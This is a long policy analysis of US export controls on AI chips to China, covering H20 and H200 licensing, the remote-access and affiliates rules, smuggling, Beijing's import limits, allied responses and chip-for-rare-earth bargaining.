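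These statements are compatible, because a manufacturer can follow the law while its products pass through several owners and end up in China. But Washington depends on Nvidia for much of its information, and Nvidia has little commercial reason to investigate closely because it earns the same revenue whether or not a chip is later smuggled. In its statement, the Justice Department also did not say whether Megaspeed broke the law. If Megaspeed's 50,000 chips did go to China and nobody is charged, other large intermediaries may conclude that they are unlikely to be prosecuted either.

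### A rule that has applied for six weeks

Deterrence also requires people to know what the law is. The affiliates rule, which applies BIS's blacklist to companies majority-owned by those on it, had been in force for about six weeks when BIS suspended it as part of the trade truce with China. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS extended it to 10 January 2027, which DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) connected to the truce.

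The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) gives no reason for the extension. BIS filed it four days before the deadline and did not consider the public comments it had received on the original rule. Until then, an exporter selling to a Chinese company's European subsidiary could not be sure whether it would need a licence the following week. The exporter now faces the same uncertainty about any shipment planned for after mid-January.

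The rule would have little direct effect on AI chips, because companies headquartered in China already need a licence for them wherever they operate. It matters more for the parts, tools and ordinary components that BIS controls less tightly. It is relevant here as evidence of how Washington treats its own regulations. A one-year suspension could have been a single concession, but renewing it for two months at a time would make a national-security rule more like a tariff deadline, which Beijing can expect to discuss at each round of talks.

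### Eighteen months of a rule nobody enforced

BIS left the AI Diffusion Rule in the regulations for 18 months after saying it would not enforce it. This was less harmful than a secret policy of non-enforcement, because exporters knew what BIS intended, but they still had to work out which parts of the text mattered. Some of it repeated earlier BIS guidance, and Morrison Foerster noted that companies were unsure whether those parts remained valid. When BIS rescinded the rule, it removed the control on model weights but kept an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its controls on foreign-made chips, so a company would have been wrong to ignore the whole rule.

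The delay also left a gap where smuggling seems to have been heaviest. The Diffusion Rule would have required a licence for advanced chips going to almost any country, including Malaysia and Singapore. Without it, exporters could generally ship to those two countries without a licence under the published rules, unless the buyer had its headquarters in China or another restricted country. BIS closed much of this gap in November 2026 by adding licence requirements for five countries. It could have dropped most of the Diffusion Rule in May 2025 but kept the licence requirement for a few high-risk countries, instead of restoring a similar requirement a year and a half later.

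### The remote-access rule

The same November 2026 rule dealt with chips that never enter China. BIS had advised companies in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore generally rent one in Malaysia.

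Suppliers now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Aggregate TPP is the sum of each chip's TPP. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s, around a hundredth of what BIS approved for Tencent alone. Operators must count linked data centres together. They also need a licence if a centre starts serving such customers after the chips arrive.

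BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos on a social network, reasoning that they do not pose the same security threat. The exemption will be hard to police, because chips used to recommend videos can be switched to training a language model the same day.

The second requirement covers exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is, except that companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter files reports. This requirement is probably the part of the rule that is most useful against smuggling, because officials can examine a doubtful buyer before the chips leave instead of trying to find the chips afterwards. It also creates a great deal of work for a small agency.

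Data centres that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Nvidia's spokesman said that the review of its H200 applications took more than half a year. Unless BIS works much faster this time, many operators will miss the deadline through no fault of their own.

BIS also made claims in the rule about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese customers remotely. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable", and the opinions of 2009 and 2014 show why. The new control may be a "logical extension of existing controls" in its purpose, as BIS describes it, but an operator who signed a five-year contract with a Chinese customer had good grounds to think it was lawful. If BIS now penalises such contracts retrospectively, other companies will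 be less willing to rely on its advice. An operator who knew that the chips would support military work has a much weaker complaint, since other restrictions already covered some such uses.

### Renewed resolve or another surprise?

There is a good case that the rule shows resolve, because it restricts profitable business for American chipmakers and their customers and covers countries that Washington wants as partners. It was also more than a reaction to the scandal at Nvidia. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* had reported months earlier that officials were planning such a rule, although Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, described it as the first policy response to the scandal. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* observed that the rule gave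 the Commerce Department an answer to its critics, so the scandal may have affected the timing.

The way the rule was made is less reassuring. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the 132-page rule on display on 16 November, and it took effect on the 19th, before the public could comment. BIS then distanced itself from the rule, saying in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), whose title uses the administration's term for AI, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, said in Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

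The White House may have wanted a strict rule and gone around an agency it considered too slow or too lenient. That would make the rule more credible. But the Treasury Secretary has also led trade negotiations with China, and Beijing has already gotten one BIS rule suspended in those talks. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably see the remote-access rule as the next one to get suspended.

The review policy also leaves room for a deal. BIS will judge applications under the remote-access control case by case, for Blackwell chips as well as H200s. A Blackwell chip bound for China still faces a presumption of denial. Under the written policy, BIS is therefore more open to letting a Chinese company use a Blackwell chip abroad than to letting it buy one, though officials may refuse both. The Commerce Secretary can also add countries to the list of five after consulting either the Secretary of State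 or the national security adviser.

The rule probably raises the risk for smugglers, because more sales will need approval in advance. For legitimate data-centre operators, it mainly adds uncertainty. An operator in Johor that has paid for guards and audits can lose a lawful customer at three months' notice, and there are no published criteria it could meet to guarantee a licence.

### Do licences affect smuggling?

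The only direct evidence comes from the H20 chip in 2025. After Washington restricted it in April, smugglers moved over $1 billion of AI chips into China by July, according to a Financial Times investigation that Epoch AI cites. When Washington eased the restriction in July, grey-market demand seemed to fall. This fits the idea that legal supply undercuts smugglers. If exceptions mainly made smugglers bolder, one would expect the opposite.

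The evidence is thin, however, and smuggling might have grown anyway. The most sought-after smuggled chip in those months was the B200, a Blackwell product far more powerful than the H20, and it was just becoming widely available. The alleged Supermicro scheme had started in 2024, before the H20 restriction. Nobody knows whether the grey market recovered once Beijing stopped Chinese companies from buying the H20s that Washington had allowed.

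Epoch AI estimates that smuggled computing power tripled, from about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. Part of the increase came from better chips, since the number of chips rose by only about two thirds. Epoch assumed that the biggest vendors could sell more during the H20 ban than at other times. It based that assumption on the Financial Times's reporting, so its model is not independent evidence that the ban caused the increase.

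There is even less evidence on the H200. Epoch AI's estimates stop at the end of 2025, three weeks after Trump announced the sales. The cases brought since then mostly concern conduct from before the announcement, so the 2026 prosecutions reflect older smuggling and better detection, and are not evidence that the licences encouraged smuggling.

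## How have China and US allies responded?

The Chinese government has let in only a small share of the chips the US offered. Chinese companies wanted far more Nvidia chips than the government would let them import, so treating "China" as a single buyer is misleading. The companies need computing power this year, while the government has been trying for more than a decade to do without American chips.

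### Beijing discourages the H20

On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington promised to license the H20, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip had a "back door" that would let outsiders track it or switch it off. Nvidia said it had none. The regulator pointed to proposals in Congress for location checks on exported chips. Such checks would help American officials find smuggled chips, but they also give Beijing a reason to distrust chips sold legally. Representative Bill Huizenga, who backed one of these bills, had said in July that it did not call for a remote off switch, although "that had been discussed", according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Approvals of H20 Chips Seen as Hurting Export Control Talks*.

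Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television in July that the United States wanted to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology, and that the United States was not offering even its third-best product. The Financial Times later reported that some Chinese leaders found the remarks insulting and that regulators pushed harder against the H20 as a result.

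The security complaint also suited Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, and the regulator published no evidence of a back door. In September it reportedly told companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia product made for the Chinese market. In November officials reportedly told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, a policy too broad to be explained by fears about one chip.

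### The H200: import permits to match the export licences

In January 2026, as BIS moved the H200 to case-by-case review, Chinese customs officials reportedly told agents that the chip could not enter the country. Other officials called in technology companies and told them not to buy it unless they had to. Beijing announced no formal ban. Later that month it reportedly gave a few large companies conditional approval, but hardly any chips arrived.

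By July Beijing was running its own review, in which companies had to tell officials how many H200s they wanted and why, and the total might stay below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). That is about a third of the nearly 580,000 H200s that BIS had approved. Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, reported that companies also had to explain why a Chinese chip would not suffice. Officials wanted companies to train models on H200s and run them on Chinese processors, so they were admitting American chips mainly for the work that Chinese chips did worst.

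ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s that summer, a small fraction of what Washington had cleared them to buy. Beijing wanted the rest kept outside the mainland to protect domestic chipmakers, but let companies ship them to Hong Kong, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). This would explain the reported stockpile there. Beijing's restriction also meant Chinese companies had to do more of their computing abroad, which the American remote-access rule made less dependable three months later.

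Prices suggest that the companies would have bought many more. One person quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) said that a server with eight H200s cost over 6 million yuan (nearly $900,000) in mainland China by the end of October 2026, about three times its price a year earlier. The increase suggests that licensed sales did not undercut smugglers, but Beijing blocked most of those sales while demand for AI was surging. Legal sales might still undercut smuggling if the chips could get through.

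Companies have also kept ordering American hardware that needs no licence. AsiaOne reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's less powerful RTX Pro 5500 cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion. That is nearly 15 times Nvidia's licensed sales to China in its best quarter for the H200 generation. The cards may not all be delivered, and Beijing had stopped purchases of a similar card the year before. Still, the size of the orders suggests that the companies expected American supply to continue, though they may have been stocking up before it ended.

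### Weakness, a trap or an unreliable supplier?

Beijing responded to the licences with some further requests, as would be expected if it had read them as weakness. After the H20 reversal in July 2025, the commerce ministry called on Washington to remove other restrictions. The Financial Times reported in August that Chinese negotiators wanted looser controls on high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese companies need for their own AI chips. President Trump said after meeting Xi Jinping in October that they had not discussed Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Beijing seems to have used its bargaining power more to seek parts for Chinese chips than to seek better American chips.

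If Beijing saw the chip sales as a trap that would make China dependent on an American supplier, it would turn the chips down even if Chinese companies wanted them. That fits its treatment of the H20 and its decision to keep H200s out of work that Chinese chips could do. Lutnick had described the trap himself, but Beijing could have recognised the risk without him.

Companies had good reason to see the chip supply as unreliable. Tencent told investors in May 2025 that it had a strong stock of chips from earlier purchases, but in November it said that its capital spending for the year would fall short of its plans because it could not get enough AI chips. Beijing then blocked the H200 in January 2026 and admitted a few in August, and Nvidia stopped selling the chip in November without explanation. Much of this uncertainty came from Beijing, but it still affected the plans of any company hoping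 to build around the H200.

Fear of a trap and doubts about supply both give China reason to build more chips at home, so its investment can't show which mattered more. Beijing's decision to ease its limits in July 2026 is more revealing, because it came without any new American concession. Shi Shenchang, an export-control lawyer in Shanghai, told Feng that domestic chips were unlikely to close China's shortage of computing power in the near term. Analysts saw the easing as temporary help with training while Chinese chipmakers caught up. Beijing seems to have been responding to its own industry's shortage, and there is little sign that it had become more confident in Washington's offers.

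Official statements after the remote-access rule of November 2026 suggest that Beijing regards the controls as part of its bargain with Washington. A foreign ministry spokesman called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against the two sides' "common understandings", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said such practices departed from a consensus between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

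This expectation predates the revenue-sharing deals, though the deals may have strengthened it. The ministry made almost the same complaint in May 2025, when BIS warned companies about using Huawei's Ascend chips shortly after a trade truce. The first revenue share came three months later.

Beijing may also distinguish between the president and his officials. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said Chinese officials blamed the latest restrictions on divisions within the administration, which gave them a reason to protect the relationship with Trump. She said Xi's team needed to "negotiate night and day" with the administration's friendlier members, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). If Chinese officials do think this way, they will respond to a strict rule from BIS or the Treasury by appealing to the White House,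 as they did after the ban on ZTE in 2018, rather than treating the policy as fixed.

### China was already building its own chips

China began investing in its own chip industry long before the H20 deal, although distrust of such an exception would be expected to produce the same response. Beijing set up a national chip investment fund of about 139 billion yuan in 2014, a second of about 204 billion in 2019 and a third of 344 billion in May 2024, more than a year before the deal. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that earlier American controls led Chinese companies and research organisations to invest in substitutes "at an unprecedented pace", including some that had been less committed to reducing their reliance on American technology.

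Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI chips, reported revenue of less than 200 million yuan for the first nine months of 2024 and about five times that for the last three.

| Quarter | Position of the H20 | Cambricon's revenue (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | On sale in China | 0.99 |
| January to March 2025 | On sale in China | 1.11 |
| April to June 2025 | Licence required; sales stop | 1.77 |
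| July to September 2025 | Licences granted; Beijing discourages purchases | 1.73 |

Cambricon's revenue took off in late 2024, before Washington halted H20 sales or later licensed them. It rose by 59 percent in the quarter of the halt, which fits the idea that a ban helps Chinese chipmakers, and then levelled off. The new licences probably didn't cause the plateau, because few H20s were sold and Beijing was steering buyers towards Chinese products. Production limits could explain it, since a chip designer can sell only what a factory makes for it.

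Other evidence suggests the same continuity. In September 2025, Huawei announced plans for new AI chips in each of the next three years, work it must have begun well before August. MetaX, another Chinese designer, listed its shares in Shanghai nine days after Trump announced the H200 sales, and they rose by almost 700 percent on the first day. New shares in China are often priced artificially low, so the size of the jump means little, but investors plainly did not expect the H200 to destroy the market for Chinese chips.

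The licences may still have affected the pace of China's investment. Measuring that effect would require knowing how much China would have spent if Washington had kept refusing licences, and Beijing's import limits make the effect even harder to isolate. A dependable supply of H200s might have weakened Chinese chipmakers, as some defenders of the sales hope, but neither government allowed such a supply, so the idea remains untested.

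### What allies have done since July 2025

The prediction is that allies will delay new controls or ask for exceptions of their own. Any test of this has to start from the date of the H20 reversal, because several governments tightened their rules shortly before it. The Netherlands extended its licensing to more equipment for measuring and inspecting chips in April 2025. Japan added advanced semiconductor items to its controls in May, and Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC on its export blacklist in June. On 14 July, the day Nvidia announced that the H20 would return to China, Malaysia began requiring permits to re-export American AI chips.

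These measures show that American pressure, or a shared view of the threat, was still producing results before the reversal, but they are not evidence of the reversal's effects. Some later changes are also poor evidence of those effects. For example, Japan's broader licensing rules for goods with possible military uses took effect in October 2025, but the government had published them in April.

The Dutch experience with Nexperia came after the reversal and bears more directly on whether allies can rely on Washington. Nexperia makes simple chips for cars and other products in Europe and China, and its Chinese owner, Wingtech, was on the BIS blacklist. On 29 September 2025 BIS issued its affiliates rule, which would have extended the restrictions to Nexperia. The next day the Dutch government took powers to block decisions at the company. Court papers later showed that American officials had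 told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its Chinese chief executive to win an exemption. The Dutch government said it had acted because of serious failings in how the company was run, not under American pressure.

China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, and European carmakers warned of shortages. Then Washington suspended the affiliates rule as part of its truce with Beijing, and nine days later the Dutch suspended their own order. The case shows that an ally that expects an American rule to last can suffer China's retaliation while Washington negotiates its own settlement. The Dutch order was not an export control, though, and the Dutch government had its own complaints about Nexperia. The case gives allies a reason to hesitate next time, but it does not prove that any of them has hesitated.

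South Korean and Taiwanese companies also found that American permission had become less secure. Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC had standing approval to bring American equipment into their Chinese factories. In August and September 2025 the US government withdrew that approval, effective at the end of the year. It later granted annual licences for 2026. The companies kept operating, but they now have to plan factories that run for decades around permission that may last a year. The South Korean government responded by negotiating for its companies. South Korea also gains from the H200 exception, because Samsung and SK Hynix make the kind of memory Nvidia's AI chips need.

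Allies kept cooperating with the United States. On 12 December 2025, four days after the H200 announcement, Japan and South Korea signed the Pax Silica declaration, an American-led statement on securing supply chains for AI and protecting sensitive technology. The Netherlands and Taiwan took part in the meeting but did not sign. This is only weak evidence against a sudden loss of American influence, because the declaration is not binding and signing it required almost no sacrifice. Singapore also signed, and less than a year later BIS named it among the five countries whose buyers need a licence for advanced chips.

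No ally appears to have said publicly that it refused a new control because of the H20 or H200 sales. Governments seldom publish such refusals, so one could have happened in private. A government that now declines to restrict chipmaking equipment may be worried about Chinese retaliation as much as about US resolve. China imposed sweeping controls on rare earths in 2025 and banned exports of dual-use goods to Japan in January 2026 during a dispute over Taiwan.

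### What experts expected

Much of the argument that the United States has lost credibility with its allies rests on forecasts. Divyansh Kaushik, of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies, warned in July 2025 that Washington could no longer easily ask the Dutch and Japanese to match its controls when "tomorrow we may decide to sell to China", Export Compliance Daily reported. Emily Kilcrease, of the think tank CNAS, said that the two countries would have to ask "how durable the U.S. position is going to be", according to the same publication's *Allies Viewed as Less Willing to De-Risk From China*.

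Kaushik and Kilcrease have both worked closely on these policies, and their reasoning is sound. But they were describing what they would think if they were in Tokyo or The Hague, not reporting a decision by either government. CNAS (2026) went further in March, writing that the administration had found itself "isolated and off balance" instead of leading a coalition to reduce dependence on China. That judgement is about what had already happened, but it concerns tariffs and trade policy as a whole. Allies angry about tariffs might resist American requests even if the US had licensed no chips.

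### A war game in which partners waited

Kilcrease's view drew on a war game that CNAS ran on 17 March 2025, about three weeks before Washington restricted the H20. *Game Over?* (Kilcrease and Gertz, 2025) describes the game, in which former officials and other experts played on five teams representing the United States, China, Europe, North America and the rest of the world, which included Japan and South Korea. Over three turns, set between April 2025 and October 2026, American tariffs rose and the other teams chose whether to retaliate, negotiate or work together. The organisers played President Trump and could overrule the American team.

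At first, several teams offered to act with the United States against China. The European team was willing to join significant sanctions, and the North American team proposed closer investment screening and stricter rules to keep Chinese goods from benefiting from its trade agreement. Then the organisers, writing as Trump, posted that he would seek a "big, beautiful deal" with Beijing. The American team paused or reversed its harsher measures, and other teams stopped work on theirs until they knew the deal's terms. The final agreements kept only much weaker versions of these measures.

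Kilcrease later said that the teams "froze", and that none wanted to think seriously about reducing dependence on China once Washington had stopped pushing. The written account is milder. It reports that some measures survived and suggests that the teams were waiting for information. Allies may be more likely to come back once the terms are known if they were waiting for clarity than if they had lost faith in Washington.

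The game has little statistical weight because CNAS ran it once, with one set of players, and had no comparison in which Trump sought no deal with China. The organisers introduced the deal themselves, so the result isn't evidence of how likely such a deal was. Kilcrease and Gertz warn against treating the outcome as a prediction. The players were also negotiating over tariffs, and no team had to decide whether to ban sales of a particular machine while American companies sold chips.

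A deal with China did damage in the game, but the American team still won. Its partners made substantial concessions because they needed access to the American market, and they preferred to deal with Washington as long as it seemed willing to negotiate in good faith. This is consistent with the sanctions research that found that dependence matters more than signals of resolve. Kilcrease and Gertz argue that the real administration would struggle to repeat this success because the tariffs in the game were steady, while the real ones kept changing.

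### Did bargaining over chips open talks on AI?

Defenders of negotiation might point instead to the talks between Trump and Xi, who met three times in 2026 with AI on the agenda. Their May meeting in Beijing produced no signed agreement on AI safeguards (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to continue working through a new Board of Trade. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

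The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after BIS released the remote-access rule. They agreed that AI needs "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into how to define it.

The order of events does not support the idea that Beijing was trading cooperation on AI for chips. If it had been, progress on AI should have followed the US concessions. But BIS had approved almost 880,000 chips by the time of the May meeting, which produced nothing on AI. The incident channel came when few of those chips had reached China, and the agreement on guardrails came just after Washington had tightened its rules. However, three meetings are a very small sample, and diplomats prepare such agreements months ahead.

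Beijing also had its own reasons to want the talks. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) described Xi urging AI safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted limits. Washington would not need to offer chips for something Xi was already asking for. The two governments had also talked about AI before any revenue-sharing deals, while American chip controls were getting stricter. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss its risks, and that November Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

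There is better evidence that Beijing now expects chips to be open to negotiation. It appealed to understandings between the two presidents when it objected to the remote-access rule, and the rule's timing made it an issue at the summit whether or not Washington intended that. A bargain over chips will still be hard to reach. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen for a business meeting alongside the summit, said that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or export controls (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

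China has its own export controls to bargain with. It suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but China Money Network reported that the suspension was due to expire in late November. The trade truce and the US suspension of the affiliates rule both run until 10 January 2027.

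## What is the case for bargaining with licences?

Defenders of negotiated licensing think supporters of a permanent ban overlook its drawbacks. They argue that a ban leaves the Chinese market to Huawei, gives Washington nothing to bargain with, goes out of date as chips improve and earns no money. These objections support different policies, so an argument that justifies one licence may not justify another.

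### Keeping Chinese developers on American chips

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, opposed selling China the latest American chips but wanted Nvidia to take market share from Huawei with older ones. He called the H20 a "deprecated chip" (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did not want Huawei to build a "digital Belt and Road", a reference to China's infrastructure programme abroad (Gordon, 2025, *U.S.-China chip war*). If Huawei faced no American competition in China, it could use its profits there to undercut American suppliers elsewhere.

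The argument depends more on software than on chips. Many AI developers write for CUDA, a programming platform that Nvidia has refined and stocked with ready-made code for nearly two decades. A laboratory that has built its systems on CUDA must adapt and retest them before it can move to Huawei's chips, so it will probably buy from Nvidia again. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, finds some merit in this argument, because the lock-in makes further AI spending more likely to strengthen American suppliers than Chinese ones. *Back to the Future*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, points out that the policy would also leave in place the controls on chipmaking machines, which limit China's ability to make its own chips.

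These sales are unlikely to take much revenue from Huawei, which can probably sell every AI chip it can get made. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) cited a report that advanced chips were so scarce that the Chinese government was rationing the capacity of the chipmaker SMIC. Estimates of Huawei's AI chip production for 2025 ran from 200,000, an internal US government figure, to 700,000 or more, according to Rhodium Group. Even if all 700,000 had been 910Cs, Huawei's best chip that year, the nearly 580,000 H200s that BIS approved would have supplied slightly more computing power. In such a shortage, H200s would mostly add to what Chinese companies can buy instead of replacing Huawei's chips.

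Software lock-in is a better argument, but Huawei is working to undo that lock-in. The company is reportedly developing software that would let programs written for CUDA run on its own chips. It did something similar with phones, keeping its operating system compatible with Android apps until it was ready to release a version without Android in 2024. Rhodium Group thinks the dependence strategy was arguably viable before October 2022, but that Chinese companies have since learned from three years of restrictions to prepare for the next one.

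Sacks expressed his own doubts four days after President Trump announced the H200 sales. He said that the Chinese were "rejecting our chips", probably because they wanted to be independent in semiconductors, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025). FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, argues that small imports can help China become independent by easing its shortage while its own chipmakers catch up.

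If China did become dependent, Washington would still have to decide how to use that dependence, which ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, a podcast episode about the H20, raised as an open question. Officials would have to be willing to cut off the supply to gain leverage, but dependence requires steady deliveries, and each threat would give Chinese companies another reason to find other suppliers. The episode also mentioned that, even without threats, China has more to lose from a war over Taiwan while it relies on chips made there. That is plausible, but too few H200s have been delivered so far to matter much in a decision about war.

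### A fixed lag or a fixed line

Under a sliding scale, the United States lets China buy chips a set distance behind the best American ones, and raises the limit as American chips improve. Under what Rhodium Group calls a "freeze-in-place" policy, the limit stays fixed and the gap grows. Before October 2022, Washington broadly aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead, but the Biden administration then sought as large a lead as possible.

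Suppose the best American chip has a TPP of 16,000, this figure doubles every year, and China may buy chips with a TPP of up to 4,000. After four years the best American chip has a TPP of 256,000. If Washington has frozen the limit, China can still buy only 4,000, a sixty-fourth of the best. If Washington has instead kept the limit two years behind the best chip, China can buy 64,000, which is still a quarter of the best. The sliding scale therefore preserves the American lead but gives China 16 times as much computing power per chip as a frozen limit would. It should satisfy people who care mainly about who is ahead in AI, but it will be much less reassuring to those who think a certain amount of computing power is dangerous in Chinese hands, whoever is ahead.

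The makers' specifications and outside estimates give a rough idea of where the H200 stands.

| Chip | On sale from | Approximate TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2024 | 2,400 |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 15,800 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | Late 2024 | 36,000 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 140,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2025 | 12,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 960 | Planned for late 2027 | 16,000 |

The H200 is well behind Nvidia's best chips. It was one generation behind when BIS changed its licensing policy in January 2026, and by November Nvidia was shipping Vera Rubin systems to large cloud companies, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). An H200 has less than half the computing power of a B200 and about a ninth that of a Rubin chip.

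But the H200 has about a third more computing power than the 910C, and Huawei did not plan to match that chip until late 2027. The House committee considered the 910C's successor, the 910D, a step backwards. It concluded that Chinese factories could not yet mass-produce chips as good as the 910C without the parts Huawei had obtained illegally from Taiwan. Huawei can partly compensate by linking hundreds of weaker chips, though such systems use more electricity.

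Whether the H200 is old enough to sell therefore depends on what officials compare it with. It is two generations behind the best American chip. But Chinese factories cannot make enough chips of that quality, so it fails the traditional "foreign availability" test, under which a government relaxes a control once the buyer can get an equivalent elsewhere.

Rhodium Group notes that tying the limit to Chinese progress also creates a bad incentive. Each improvement in Huawei's chips would push Washington to allow exports of a better American chip, so Beijing would gain twice by supporting Huawei. A limit tied to American chips avoids this problem, but it would rise even if Huawei made no progress.

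Washington has not committed to a sliding scale. The January 2026 rule sets another fixed ceiling, at a TPP of 21,000. Under a rule that allowed sales of chips one generation behind the newest, the B200 would have become eligible when Rubin shipped. It is still far above the ceiling. Officials have defended the H200 sales by saying that controls should evolve with technology, but they have not said how far behind the newest model a chip must be to qualify. Buyers therefore cannot tell when, or whether, Blackwell chips will become available.

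### Chips for magnets

Officials who can lift a ban have something to offer Beijing, which would gain nothing by making concessions if the ban were permanent. In July 2025, Lutnick described the H20 licences as part of a deal for rare-earth magnets, which American car and arms makers needed. China supplies around 90 percent of the world's rare earths. The exchange was one of a longer series of moves.

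| Date | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Raises tariffs to 125 percent; requires a licence for the H20 | Requires licences to export seven rare earths |
| May 2025 | Warns companies against Huawei's AI chips; restricts chip-design software and aircraft parts | Holds back rare-earth and magnet licences |
| June and July 2025 | Eases the software and aircraft restrictions; promises H20 licences | Agrees to release magnets |
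| September and October 2025 | Extends its blacklist to majority-owned affiliates | Greatly widens its rare-earth controls |
| November 2025 | Suspends the affiliates rule | Suspends the October controls and a ban on selling gallium and other minerals to the United States |
| November 2026 | Extends that suspension; restricts remote access to chips | Extends its own suspensions |

American officials disagreed about whether they were trading chips for magnets. After talks in London in June, Bessent told the Senate that there would be "no quid pro quo on chips for rare earths", according to Rhodium Group, but a month later Lutnick described such a trade. Officials also began saying in July that they had always intended the H20 ban as a bargaining chip, although the April notice had cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. If the July account was true, the security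 reason had been a pretext, and if it was false, officials had traded away a protection they believed in. Either way, Beijing has less reason to believe the next security justification.

The July exchange held for about three months. Magnet shipments recovered over the summer, but in October, after BIS issued the affiliates rule, China extended its controls to industrial diamonds, lithium-battery technology and more rare earths, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The November 2025 truce has lasted longer, but its published terms did not include AI chips for China.

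On balance, the exchange shows more Chinese leverage than American. In March 2025, American companies could buy Chinese magnets without these restrictions and Nvidia could sell the H20 without a licence. By August, Washington had eased several new restrictions but had recovered only part of its earlier access to rare earths. Rhodium Group sees the H20 decision as an implicit acknowledgement that Chinese pressure had worked. The H20 was also a weak concession, because Beijing soon discouraged companies from buying it. Chip-design software and aircraft parts gave Washington more leverage, because China had few good substitutes for them.

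Rhodium Group distinguishes "foundational" controls, which Washington uses to hold back China's chip industry, from "transactional" ones, which it uses for bargaining. It counts the restrictions on chipmaking machines as foundational and those on design software as transactional. A government can trade away a transactional control without much damage to its credibility if everyone understood the control's purpose from the start. Trading away the H20 restriction did more damage because officials had presented it as a security measure in April and then as a bargaining chip in July.

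More recent events suggest that Washington may not need to offer chips to keep minerals flowing. On 24 November 2026, nine days after BIS released its remote-access rule, China extended the suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said Beijing still had a "re-escalation switch" in case the next chip measure went further, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). Beijing had other reasons for restraint, including a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027, so a single extension does not prove that chip sales are unnecessary.

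### Can a fixed rule keep up?

A fixed limit encourages companies to design products that fall just below it. Nvidia designed the H20 this way. William Reinsch, a trade specialist, gives an older example in CSIS's *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?*. In 1983 the United States imposed tariffs on Japanese motorcycles with engines larger than 700cc, and within a few months manufacturers were selling 695cc models. Officials with some discretion can respond to such a product without first rewriting a general rule.

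The remote-access rule shows the value of this flexibility. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 Chinese companies would get nearly a third of their advanced computing power from rented foreign data centres and another 7 percent from smuggled chips, The Straits Times reported. A control that covered only shipments to China would have missed the rented computing power, the larger of the two sources. But officials were slow to use their flexibility, as BIS had advised companies since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export.

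Flexibility can justify an exception only if something relevant to security has changed. The arrival of two newer generations of Nvidia chips is a relevant change for the H200. A relevant change is much harder to find for the H20 between April and July 2025. Nvidia had given that chip little raw computing power but plenty of memory, which made it good at running trained models, and it was just as good at this in July as in April.

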